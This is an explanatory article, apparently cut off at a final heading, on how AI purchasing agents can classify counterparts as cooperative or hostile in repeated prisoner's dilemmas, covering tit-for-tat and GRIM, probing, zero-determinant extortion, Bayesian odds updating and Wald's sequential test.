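# How AI agents tell cooperative from hostile counterparts in repeated interactions

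## Repeated games and the two ways to misjudge a stranger

An AI agent that repeatedly deals with an unfamiliar agent has to judge whether the other will return cooperation or take advantage of it. Economists, biologists and computer scientists study this problem with repeated games, in which the same players repeatedly face the same choice and can react to earlier rounds. The problem now also arises in commerce. In November 2026 Amazon began letting companies give AI agents a budget to buy software on its AWS Marketplace without a person approving each purchase, as Shao reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026). Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators that close binding deals with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). When the other firm also uses an AI agent, the two programs deal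 with each other directly.

Suppose two manufacturers each hold surplus parts the other needs. Each uses an AI agent to buy supplies, and the two agents arrange a swap every month. Both batches leave on the same day, so each agent has to decide what to send before it can inspect what is coming. It can send sound parts, or send rejects and keep the sound ones for another sale. The agents have never dealt with each other before, and neither can look up how the other has treated anyone else or knows what instructions the other firm wrote. Both firms expect the swaps to go on for many months.

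### Why defection wins a single round

Game theorists call a choice with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such puzzles at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners that gave the game its name. Each player either cooperates (C, here sending sound parts) or defects (D, sending rejects) without seeing the other's choice. The usual payoffs are T = 5, the "temptation" for defecting alone; R = 3, the "reward" for mutual cooperation; P = 1, the "punishment" for mutual defection; and S = 0, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone. The table lists the agent's payoff first and its counterpart's second. A "counterpart" is the other agent in an interaction, whatever its aims.

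| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the counterpart cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the counterpart defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defection is better either way, and since the same holds for the counterpart, two agents that reason like this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each. (Taking turns at exploiting each other would not help: 5 and 0 in alternation average 2.5.)

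The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that, for the argument to hold, each player needs to know only its own payoffs. So in a single round it makes no difference who the stranger is, and an agent would waste any effort it spent finding out. Judging a counterpart matters only when the judgement can affect later rounds.

### Repetition and the continuation probability

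Repetition alone does not sustain cooperation if both sides know when the game will end. Suppose the firms have agreed on exactly twelve swaps. Nothing follows the twelfth, so both agents defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the eleventh, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. It depends on each side being certain that the other reasons this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a slight chance of the other player following some rule other than constant defection can make frequent cooperation rational. In practice, people in long games of known length play much as they do in open-ended ones until the last few rounds.

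Most current work uses games with no known last round. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability δ, called the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is two rounds at δ = 0.5 and ten at δ = 0.9. δ can also stand for a discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round, and the mathematics barely changes.

Whether cooperation pays now depends on how the counterpart reacts to a defection. The harshest reaction is that of GRIM, a rule that cooperates until the other side first defects and then defects for ever. An agent that always cooperates with a GRIM player expects

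3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

An agent that defects at once gets 5 in that round. From then on GRIM defects, and the best the agent can do is defect too, for 1 a round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. In general, the condition is δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). A defection gains 2 points today and loses 2 points in every later round, so it has no net benefit once the agent expects at least one more round. At δ = 0.9, the agent expects 30 points from cooperating and 14 from defecting. At δ = 0.3, it expects about 4.3 and 5.4, so defecting is better. Delaying the defection doesn't change this, because the agent faces the same comparison at the start of each round as long as both have cooperated so far.

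### Five types of counterpart

That calculation took GRIM as given, but neither purchasing agent knows the other's type, meaning the complete rule of behaviour that maps the history of play to the next move. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) explain in *Reputations in Repeated Games* why theorists need this idea. In the standard theory, everyone knows everyone's payoffs, so even after a firm has provided good service a hundred times, its customers have no more reason to expect good service than they had at the start. Past conduct becomes evidence once the observer is unsure which type it is facing. In an early and influential model of this kind, a player almost certainly has ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs, but there is a small chance that it can only copy the other side's last move.

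Five simple types recur throughout the literature. The table gives their first three moves against a defector, meaning a counterpart that defects in every round.

| Type | Rule | Moves in rounds 1–3 | Points for the type | Points for the defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | Always cooperate | C, C, C | 0 | 15 |
| ALLD | Always defect | D, D, D | 3 | 3 |
| RANDOM | Choose by coin flip | Any sequence | 1.5 on average | 9 on average |
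| TFT (tit-for-tat) | Cooperate first, then copy the other's last move | C, D, D | 2 | 7 |
| GRIM | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever | C, D, D | 2 | 7 |

Against the defector, TFT and GRIM score one point less than ALLD in the first round and the same as ALLD after that. They make the same moves here, but if the defector cooperated in round two, TFT would cooperate in round three and GRIM would keep defecting.

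No single rule does best against all five types of counterpart. Against ALLC, ALLD and RANDOM, the best policy is to defect in every round, since nothing the agent does affects their later moves. Against GRIM, cooperating is best whenever δ is at least 0.5. The threshold is slightly higher against TFT, which cooperates again once the agent does. An agent can therefore defect for 5, cooperate for 0 while TFT retaliates, and then start again. That cycle is worth 5/(1 − δ²), and steady cooperation matches it only when δ reaches two thirds.

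Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, made this an experimental subject with two computer tournaments in which submitted programs played the repeated game against one another. TFT won both. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports the first tournament, and *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports the second, whose 62 entrants had seen the first results. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and much of the later work has kept them.

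It is unclear how far TFT's victory generalises. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs to run again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. TFT won about 63% of the replays. Most of the rest went to an entry by Otto Borufsen, which plays much like TFT but checks every 25 rounds how often its counterpart has cooperated, and switches to defection if the counterpart looks random or mostly uncooperative. Borufsen's program did not win in 1980, when the average cooperation rate in the field was about 75%. But when Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, it finished 16th, ahead of every other original entry including TFT. This suggests that explicitly judging the counterpart helps more in a more varied field. The evidence is weak, though, because the program also has ways of escaping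 cycles of retaliation, which may account for part of its success.

### How the two kinds of AI agent choose a move

Axelrod's entrants all wrote their rules by hand, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns its rule by trial and error. This rule, called a policy, gives the probability of each move in each situation the agent can tell apart. In the prisoner's dilemma, a situation might be just the pair of moves made in the last round. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate of the long-run payoff from each move in each situation. It usually picks the move with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other. After each round, it shifts its estimate for the chosen move partway toward the payoff it received plus δ times the best estimate for the next situation.

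Suppose all estimates start at 0 and each shift covers a tenth of the gap. Defecting on a cooperator then raises the estimate for defection to 0.5, while mutual cooperation raises the estimate for cooperation to only 0.3. Later punishment affects these estimates slowly, through the estimates for later situations, so the agent can learn to defect well before its estimates reflect the punishment that follows. The procedure doesn't require the agent to form a view of who its counterpart is.

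Some agents keep learning during play, and others finish learning beforehand and then follow a fixed rule. Pre-trained rules took most of the top places in Knight and colleagues' enlarged field of 272. The researchers describe these rules as products of reinforcement learning in a broad sense, since they were trained with evolutionary algorithms and particle swarm optimisation, a related search method.

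A language model agent is a large language model that reads the rules and the history as text and writes out its move. Its parameters normally stay the same from round to round, so it can learn about a particular counterpart only from that text. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, used a typical setup. In every round, they told the model the four payoffs, the 70% chance of at least one more round, and the moves from up to ten recent rounds. They then asked it to think step by step about what the other player was likely to do and what would best serve its own long-run interest, and to end with a line naming its action. The prompt never named the game or the counterpart's rule.

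The counterpart was one of the five types above. A 70% chance of continuing makes cooperation the best policy against both GRIM and TFT, though only barely against TFT. The games always ran for thirty rounds, which would happen about three times in 100,000 if the stated chance were real. The model was fairly small, with 14 billion parameters, so its error rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

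### False trust and false alarm

To decide how to behave, an agent can group the many possible types of counterpart into cooperative and hostile. A cooperative counterpart will keep cooperating if the agent cooperates with it, as ALLC, TFT and GRIM all will. A hostile counterpart will exploit cooperation whenever it benefits from doing so, or will harm the other side on purpose. ALLD is the clearest example. RANDOM fits neither description well. The agent can make two errors, mistaking a cooperative counterpart for a hostile one or a hostile counterpart for a cooperative one.

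| | Verdict: cooperative | Verdict: hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly cooperative** | Correct: mutual cooperation can continue | False alarm: needless defection |
| **Truly hostile** | False trust: exploitation | Correct: the agent defects to protect itself |

In the parts trade, false trust means one agent keeps shipping sound components to a firm that ships rejects every month. A false alarm means it starts shipping rejects to a firm that would have cooperated. The loss from each mistake depends on how many rounds are left.

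A false alarm can happen even when the counterpart has done nothing wrong. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that have different information about what an item is worth to the buyer. Both may apply the same rule for splitting the gains fairly and still fail to trade, because each applies it to its own estimate. A buying agent in that position could easily mistake an honest offer for a greedy one.

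An agent can also defect against a cooperative counterpart without having misjudged it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues score defection as the optimal move against ALLC, which is correct by the payoffs because ALLC never retaliates. An agent that correctly identifies ALLC and then exploits it has judged well, but it is then a hostile counterpart to ALLC.

The two mistakes also leave different evidence in the history of play. An agent that trusts ALLD gets 0 in every round, which is evidence that its trust is misplaced. An agent that mistakes TFT for a defector will defect, TFT will copy the defection, and the history will seem to confirm the mistake. Tirapongprasert and colleagues observed this in their games against TFT. As mutual defections accumulated in the ten-round window, the model increasingly mistook TFT for ALLD and became more likely to defect again. The mistake was understandable,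 since ALLD would also have produced ten rounds of mutual defection, but the model's own defections had helped to produce them. The model could have told the two apart by cooperating once, giving up one point in that round. TFT would have cooperated in the next round, while ALLD would have defected again.

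## What makes a counterpart cooperative or hostile, and which kinds look alike

When a crate of rejects arrives, the purchasing agent doesn't know why its counterpart sent it. The other firm may have told its agent to cheat, its agent may be retaliating for an earlier bad batch, or a warehouse may have mixed up two pallets. The word "hostile" doesn't separate these cases, because people use it to describe conduct (the counterpart defects), payoffs (it gains from defecting) and intent (it wants the other side to lose).

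### Conduct, payoffs and intent

An agent can directly observe only its counterpart's conduct. Past conduct alone is a poor guide, because the agent's next move should depend on how the counterpart will respond to it. Payoffs alone are also a poor guide, because every player of a prisoner's dilemma gains from defecting in a single round and would therefore count as hostile. Over many rounds, the gain from defecting depends on the probability δ that the interaction continues and on how the other side reacts.

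One way to make intent precise is to suppose that the counterpart values each round at its own points plus *w* times the agent's points. The weight *w* is zero for a selfish counterpart, positive for a benevolent one, and negative for a spiteful one. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes a similar model of human players, whose utilities combine social factors such as fairness and social welfare. A lecture from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, also includes envy and guilt in a player's utility, and adds that anyone who learns that a player is prone to guilt could exploit that.

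With these preferences, the counterpart values defecting alone at 5, mutual cooperation at 3 + 3*w* and mutual defection at 1 + *w*. It will cooperate with a GRIM player if

δ ≥ (2 − 3*w*)/(4 − *w*).

For a selfish counterpart, this gives the usual threshold of 0.5. A counterpart with *w* = −0.5, which counts each point the agent earns as half a point lost, needs a δ of about 0.78. At δ = 0.9 it will therefore cooperate with GRIM in every round, despite its ill will. At *w* = −1 it cares only about the difference between the two scores. The threshold is then 1, so it defects however long the game is likely to last. But a selfish counterpart with no ill will also defects from the start if δ is 0.3, so neither cooperation nor defection is strong evidence of intent.

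It is more practical to keep classifying a counterpart by how it would respond to cooperation. Some AI methods assume that the agent already knows the counterpart's type. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) points out that in friend-or-foe Q-learning, the agent knows in advance whether it faces an adversary or a collaborator.

### Payoff types and commitment types

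In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), the economist John Harsanyi worked out how a player can reason about a counterpart without knowing what kind it is. The players may be unsure of one another's payoffs, available strategies and information. Harsanyi combined everything private about a player into one variable, its type. Before play begins, chance draws a type for each player, and each sees only its own. Uncertainty about the game then becomes uncertainty about the other players' types, and players can update their beliefs about those types as they watch each other move.

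Harsanyi's model assumes that everyone knows the probabilities with which players' types are drawn. A purchasing agent dealing with a stranger doesn't know them. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) drops this assumption and has the agent guess a set of possible types. A type can be anything from ALLD, which always defects, to a learning algorithm, and it need not be rational.

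Economists further divide types into what Mailath and Samuelson call payoff types, which have preferences and choose whatever serves them best over the whole game, and commitment types, which follow a fixed strategy. An agent told to maximise its firm's profit is a payoff type, and one with tit-for-tat written into its code is a commitment type. The two might send identical shipments for a year. If the firms then announce that December's swap will be the last, the profit-maximiser has no reason to send sound parts in December, but the tit-for-tat program will match the quality of what it received in November.

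The line between payoff types and types that always make the same move is not sharp, as Mailath and Samuelson acknowledge. A modeller can turn a type that always makes the same move into a payoff type by giving it 1 point for that move and 0 for any other. But whatever payoffs the modeller chooses must make the move best in the repeated game as well as in a single round. Ordinary prisoner's dilemma payoffs don't do this for ALLD. They make defection the best move in any single round, but a player who has them will cooperate with GRIM at δ = 0.9.

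The hard part for an agent is learning which fixed rule its counterpart follows. Once it knows the rule, finding the best reply is routine. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows that a counterpart with a fixed rule and a finite number of internal states turns the repeated game into a decision problem for a single agent. Against tit-for-tat (TFT), the agent only has to track its own last move, and it can work out its best policy from four numbers, one for each combination of last move and next move.

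### Five hard cases

A TFT player that is retaliating this month is acting hostile, but it still counts as cooperative because it will cooperate again as soon as the agent does. GRIM fits the definition of cooperative only until the first defection. After that it defects permanently, which makes it ALLD in practice. A verdict therefore has to be based on the history of the interaction as well as the counterpart's type. The same counterpart can be worth cooperating with in May but not in June, possibly because the agent itself defected.

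Mistakes can also disrupt cooperation between two cooperative players. Suppose two TFT players have cooperated for months and one of them sends rejects by accident. The other copies the defection the next month, the first copies that the month after, and they keep taking turns earning 5 and 0. Each now averages 2.5 points instead of 3. With two GRIM players, one accident ends cooperation for good. It makes sense to judge a counterpart by its rule and disregard its slips, but this is hard to do because the agent sees only the counterpart's moves.

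A selfish agent that cooperates because doing so raises its own payoff will exploit an ALLC player in every round, so it counts as hostile, but retaliation can deter it. GRIM deters it more than TFT does. At δ = 0.6, for example, it will cooperate steadily with GRIM but alternate between defection and cooperation against TFT, so the same agent would look like a reliable partner to a GRIM player and a cheat to a TFT player.

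The mildly spiteful counterpart (*w* = −0.5) behaves much like the selfish one. It needs a longer horizon, but the threat of retaliation can still keep it cooperating. Extending the contract would help with both, but not with the counterpart that cares only about coming out ahead or with a program that always defects. All four may defect in every round when δ is low, so an agent that sees only defections can't tell whether better incentives would help.

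No counterpart is safer to trust than ALLC, which always cooperates, but it gives the other side no reason to cooperate. An agent that wants selfish counterparts to cooperate therefore has to show them that it is not ALLC.

### Types that produce the same moves

Two types are observationally equivalent after a given history if they would have made the same moves. As long as both sides cooperate, GRIM, TFT and ALLC are observationally equivalent, and so is a selfish counterpart that expects retaliation. A hundred months of sound parts don't help the agent tell which of them it is facing, because each was certain to send them.

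Albrecht and Stone note that an agent can often identify a counterpart's type after only a few observations, provided it considers the true type or something close to it. Identification is this fast only if the candidate types predict different moves. Albrecht and Stone also describe a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer that players who learn this way eventually predict future play as accurately as one likes, if their beliefs give some probability to everything that can actually happen. But a player can predict actual play perfectly and still be wrong about how its counterpart would respond to moves it never makes. Suppose two ALLC players each take the other for GRIM. Each expects cooperation and is always right, so neither discovers its mistake.

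An agent that intends to keep cooperating mostly doesn't need to know whether it faces GRIM, TFT or ALLC, since all three will cooperate in return. Not knowing the counterpart's strategy does more harm in a run of mutual defection, where TFT looks like ALLD and the agent may settle for 1 point a round when it could have 3.

### Probing and its price

An agent can tell apart counterparts that look alike by using a probe, a move for which it accepts some loss to learn how the counterpart responds. In the table, the probe is a single defection in round 2.

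| Round | Agent | ALLC | TFT | GRIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C |
| 2 | D | C | C | C |
| 3 | C | C | D | D |
| 4 | C | C | C | D |

The agent can identify ALLC in round 3, because ALLC still cooperates after the agent defects in round 2. TFT and GRIM both defect in round 3, so the agent can't distinguish them until round 4. Because the agent went back to cooperating in round 3, TFT cooperates again in round 4, while GRIM keeps defecting.

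How much an agent loses or gains by defecting to test its counterpart depends on which of the three strategies it faces. At δ = 0.9, an agent that always cooperates expects 30 points against any of them. If it defects once against TFT and then cooperates, it expects 29.3, a loss of 0.7. Against GRIM, the most it can expect after defecting is 14, a loss of 16. Against ALLC, it can keep defecting and expect 50. A selfish agent that is unsure only between ALLC and GRIM should therefore test its counterpart if it thinks the chance of ALLC is above 16/36, or about 44%. So a population with many ALLC players gives selfish agents a reason to test everyone, including GRIM players, which never cooperate again after a defection.

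Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, use the same pair of types to show a limit on all learning of this kind. No learner can find the best policy against both ALLC and GRIM within one game, because it has to defect to tell them apart, and that defection ends any chance of cooperation with GRIM. Their own learning method assumes that the counterpart will respond in the most favourable way in any situation it has not yet seen. This leads the learner to explore, which is useful when every situation can recur but disastrous against GRIM. They suggest that an agent that meets a series of counterparts from the same population can use what it learned by defecting against one when it plays the next. This doesn't help an agent with only one counterpart, such as a firm in a single long contract with another firm.

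Carmel and Markovitch (1997), in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, built an agent that learned models of its rivals in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and found that exploration improved its results significantly. The simplest way to explore is to make a random move now and then, but as Albrecht and Stone explain, this ignores the risk that the test itself will change how the counterpart behaves. Carmel and Markovitch (1998) instead gave the agent several possible models of its counterpart, each with a probability, and had it look ahead to value each move for both its likely long-run points and what it would reveal. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, this lookahead did better than other ways of exploring. It can avoid ruinous tests only if the models include an unforgiving strategy like GRIM, because otherwise the agent won't predict the harm from defecting once.

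Cooperating to find out whether a constant defector is really TFT loses far fewer points. Both sides move at the same time, so the agent must choose its second move before it sees the response to its first. If it cooperates in both rounds and the counterpart is ALLD, it loses 1 point in each, or 1.9 points in total after discounting at δ = 0.9. If the counterpart is TFT, the agent expects 27 points instead of 10. The probe is worth making if the chance that the counterpart is TFT is more than about one in ten.

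A test defection also looks exactly like an accidental one to the agent that receives it. If that agent doesn't retaliate, a cooperator that defected by accident will go back to sending sound parts, while a selfish prober will conclude that its counterpart always cooperates (ALLC) and keep defecting.

### Extortion behind a high cooperation rate

A single move is ambiguous, and how often a counterpart cooperates can also be a badly misleading sign of its intent. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of strategies that show this. A player using one looks only at the last round and cooperates with a fixed probability after each of its four possible outcomes. By choosing these probabilities carefully, the player can force a fixed linear relationship between the two sides' long-run average scores,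 whatever the other side does. Press and Dyson called these zero-determinant strategies because their proof sets a certain determinant to zero. The extortionate ones guarantee that the player's surplus, meaning its average score above the 1 point for mutual defection, is a fixed multiple of the other side's surplus.

The table gives their example with a multiple of 3. It lists the extortioner's move first.

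| Last round | Chance of cooperating next | Change in cooperation, in 26ths | Extortioner's surplus | Counterpart's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| CD | 1/2 | −13 | −1 | 4 |
| DC | 7/26 | +7 | 4 | −1 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column shows the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After CC, for example, the chance falls from 26/26 to 22/26. In every row, this change, counted in 26ths, equals the extortioner's surplus minus three times the counterpart's. Over a long game the changes must average zero, because a cooperation rate can't keep rising or falling forever. So the extortioner's average surplus is three times its counterpart's.

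Against ALLC, only CC and DC ever occur. If *x* is the extortioner's long-run cooperation rate, then

*x* = (11/13)*x* + (7/26)(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 7/11, or about 64%. The extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 ≈ 3.73 points a round and ALLC averages 3 × 7/11 ≈ 1.91. Their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91. An observer who counted moves would see a mostly cooperative partner. It nevertheless earns almost twice as much as the player that never defects, and more than the 3 points it could get from mutual cooperation.

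Defecting more often doesn't help the victim, because its surplus is always a third of the extortioner's and both are highest when the victim cooperates fully. Press and Dyson simulated a counterpart that adjusted its behaviour in small steps to raise its own score against an extortioner with a multiple of 5. All ten runs they plotted ended with the extortioner at its maximum of 3.94 and the counterpart at 1.59. A counterpart that understands what is happening can refuse to cooperate and lower both scores to 1, in the hope that the extortioner will reduce its multiple. That makes the game an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other accepts it or leaves both worse off. Refusing is pointless if the extortioner is a fixed program that nobody is watching, because its multiple won't change.

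Laboratory results fit this account. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), people played against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. After a period of learning, the people cooperated with both kinds at similar rates. The extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones when the game was long enough and the players knew they were facing a computer.

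An extortioner earns less against TFT. If a TFT player and the extortioner in the table both begin by cooperating, they fall into mutual defection after about nine rounds on average. The defection is permanent because the extortioner never cooperates after DD and TFT copies its last move. From then on, their record looks like that of two ALLD players.

Generous zero-determinant strategies tie the scores to the payoff for mutual cooperation instead. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) defines them as strategies under which either both players get the full reward or the generous player earns less than its counterpart. One such strategy for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 cooperates with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 after CC, CD, DC and DD. It always cooperates with ALLC, but against ALLD it cooperates in only 22% of rounds and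 averages 0.78 points to the defector's 1.89. Anyone who chose a partner by comparing that 22% with the extortioner's 64% against ALLC would wrongly choose the extortioner.

Stewart and Plotkin found that generosity tends to replace extortion when players copy successful strategies. Their simulated populations of 100 began with extortioners and moved toward generous strategies. This is some reason to expect fewer extortioners among strangers, but it depends on strategies spreading according to how well they do against the whole population. An agent that a firm writes to deal with one supplier isn't selected that way.

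An agent can look for extortion by estimating how its counterpart responds to each of the four outcomes of a round. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) estimates these responses from the record of play, then measures how far they lie from the nearest extortionate strategy. With 60 matches of 2,000 rounds each, this method recovered the multiple of a factor-3 extortioner almost exactly. Short records are much less reliable. In a 20-round example, a strategy that cooperates half the time after CD (it cooperated and its opponent defected) did so in only one case out of five. Some responses may never appear in the record. An agent that always cooperates can't learn what an extortioner does after CD or DD, because both outcomes require the agent to defect.

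Even a good estimate may apply only to the pair of players that produced it. In Knight and colleagues' tournament of 204 strategies, the factor-3 extortioner outscored its counterpart in 86% of matches but finished 202nd overall because it spent most of its time in mutual defection. The highest-scoring strategies, which earlier researchers had trained to maximise their scores, extorted many of the weaker players and cooperated with one another.

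## How many rounds it takes to classify a stranger

An agent needs a long record to reconstruct how an extortioner responds to all four outcomes of a round. Deciding which of two known types it faces can take far fewer rounds, and the agent can estimate the number beforehand. That number depends mainly on how differently the two types behave.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose the purchasing agent believes there are two kinds of firm. A cooperative firm sends sound parts in 90% of months and defective ones in the other 10%, because its warehouse makes mistakes. A hostile firm sends sound parts in only 10% of months. The agent sends sound parts itself while it is classifying a firm, so it can rule out retaliation as the reason for a bad batch.

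Before the first delivery the agent has prior odds, meaning the probability that the firm is cooperative divided by the probability that it is hostile. After each delivery it multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that delivery is from a cooperative firm than from a hostile one:

new odds = old odds × P(move | cooperative) / P(move | hostile).

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. A sound batch multiplies the odds that the counterpart is cooperative by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a bad batch multiplies them by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. An agent that starts from even odds and receives three sound batches and one bad one ends at 9 × 9 × 9 × 1/9 = 81 to 1 in favour of "cooperative". The order makes no difference here because only the lead counts, which is the number of sound batches minus the number of bad ones.

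The calculation assumes that the firm's type stays the same. If a firm switched to cheating after twenty sound batches in a row, it would take twenty bad ones to bring the odds back to even. Albrecht and colleagues also study counterparts whose type can change during play, and analyse other ways of combining the evidence about them.

### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when an observer who collects evidence piece by piece should stop. In Wald's sequential test, the observer keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios and decides as soon as it passes an upper or lower threshold. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

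If the agent starts from even odds and requires odds of at least 99 to 1 to classify the stranger either way, the thresholds are ln 99 ≈ 4.60 and −4.60. Each sound batch adds ln 9 ≈ 2.20 to the total, and each bad batch subtracts the same amount. A lead of two batches gives only 4.39, so the agent needs three more batches of one kind than of the other.

A cooperative firm sends three sound batches in a row 73% of the time, which ends the test in round 3. The odds at the end of the test are 9³ = 729 to 1, so it reaches the correct verdict, at a lead of +3, in 729 of 730 cases and the wrong one, at −3, in the remaining case. The average final lead is therefore 3 × 728/730 ≈ 2.99. The lead grows by an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per round, so the test takes an average of 2.99/0.8 ≈ 3.7 rounds. By symmetry, the average is the same for a hostile firm.

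If cooperative firms send sound parts 60% of the time and hostile ones 40%, a sound batch multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A lead of eleven gives odds of 86 to 1 and a lead of twelve gives 130 to 1, so the agent needs twelve. The lead grows by an average of only 0.2 a round and ends at an average of about 11.8, so classifying a firm takes about 11.8/0.2 = 59 rounds on average.

| | Rates of 90% and 10% | Rates of 60% and 40% |
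|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of one cooperation | 9 | 1.5 |
| Lead needed for 99 to 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Average change in the lead per round | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average rounds to a verdict | 3.7 | 59 |
| Chance of a wrong verdict | 0.14% | 0.76% |

In the second case the agent needs four times the lead and gains it a quarter as fast, which accounts for the sixteenfold difference. Poor inspection alone could turn the first case into the second. If the agent's inspector misjudged three of every eight batches, a firm that sent sound parts 90% of the time would appear to send them 60% of the time, and one that sent them 10% of the time would appear to send them 40% of the time.

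At δ = 0.9, the agent expects ten rounds in all, so it has time for a test that averages 3.7 rounds. An average of 59 is far too long, because the swaps have only about a 1 in 450 chance of reaching round 59. Accepting odds of 9 to 1 would cut the averages to 1 and 25 rounds, but the agent would then misjudge 10% and 8% of firms, respectively. If the agent instead fixed the number of rounds in advance, it would have to watch about 140 every time to match the sequential test's 0.76% error rate at 60% and 40%.

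### Suspicious and trusting priors

A suspicious agent might start by assuming that only one stranger in ten is cooperative, which is odds of 1 to 9. If cooperative strangers deliver sound batches 90% of the time and hostile ones 10%, the agent must see four more sound batches than bad ones to reach odds of 99 to 1 that a stranger is cooperative, but only two more bad batches than sound ones to reach 99 to 1 that it is hostile. If the rates are 60% and 40%, it needs differences of seventeen and six.

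| Prior odds | Firm's true kind | Average rounds (wrong verdicts) at 90% and 10% | Average rounds (wrong verdicts) at 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Either | 3.7 (0.14%) | 59 (0.76%) |
| 1 to 9 | Cooperative | 4.9 (1.2%) | 75 (8.8%) |
| 1 to 9 | Hostile | 2.5 (0.02%) | 30 (0.09%) |

For a trusting agent that starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a firm is cooperative, the last two rows swap. The agent accepts cooperative firms quickly, takes longer to classify hostile ones, and mistakenly trusts 1.2% or 8.8% of the hostile firms.

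The suspicious prior makes the agent slower to accept a cooperative firm and much more likely to classify one as hostile. Whether this is a mistake depends on how many strangers are hostile. If nine in ten are, fewer than 1% of the agent's hostile verdicts are wrong. But if half are cooperative, about 8% of its hostile verdicts are wrong when the rates are 60% and 40%. Albrecht and colleagues found in a large set of experiments that an agent's prior can considerably affect its long-run payoffs, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans. An agent that gives cooperative firms a prior probability of zero will never accept one, because multiplying zero odds by any number still gives zero.

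### Relative entropy as evidence per round

Wald's test is quick when each move carries a lot of evidence. The average amount per round is the relative entropy of the two types' behaviour. If the true type chooses move x with probability p(x) and the rival type chooses it with probability q(x), then

d(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)].

The relative entropy of p with respect to q is the average log likelihood ratio when the true type produces the moves. Mailath and Samuelson explain that it also measures an observer's expected error in predicting with q when the truth is p. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

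For rates of 90% and 10%, the relative entropy is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln (1/9) ≈ 1.76. For 60% and 40%, it is about 0.081. Dividing the threshold of 4.60 by these figures gives 2.6 and 57 rounds. The exact values are higher, at 3.7 and 59, because the lead moves in whole steps and usually overshoots the threshold. The approximation is most accurate when each move provides little evidence.

The number of rounds depends on which type the stranger is. Suppose the agent starts from even odds between ALLC, which always cooperates, and RANDOM, which flips a coin. If the stranger is ALLC, each cooperation doubles the odds in favor of ALLC, the relative entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the agent needs seven rounds to pass 99 to 1. If the stranger is RANDOM, the relative entropy is infinite because a single defection rules out ALLC, and the agent needs about two rounds on average.

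An observer learns much less per round when its observations are unreliable. Mailath and Samuelson discuss a firm whose customers want to know whether it always makes a high effort or does so only half the time. If the firm always makes a high effort and customers see the effort itself, they gain 0.69 nats of information per purchase. If they see only a signal that is right two times in three, they gain about 0.06 nats and need roughly twelve times as many purchases to reach the same confidence.

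When types react to the agent, the evidence also depends on the agent's own moves. Suppose one player is a tit-for-tat player that copies the agent's last move 90% of the time, and another cooperates 90% of the time regardless. After the agent cooperates, both cooperate with probability 0.9, so their next move doesn't help tell them apart. After the agent defects, their probabilities of cooperating are 0.1 and 0.9, and the relative entropy is 1.76. If two types move with the same probabilities throughout the current course of play, the relative entropy stays at zero and no number of rounds can distinguish them.

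### A limit on total prediction error

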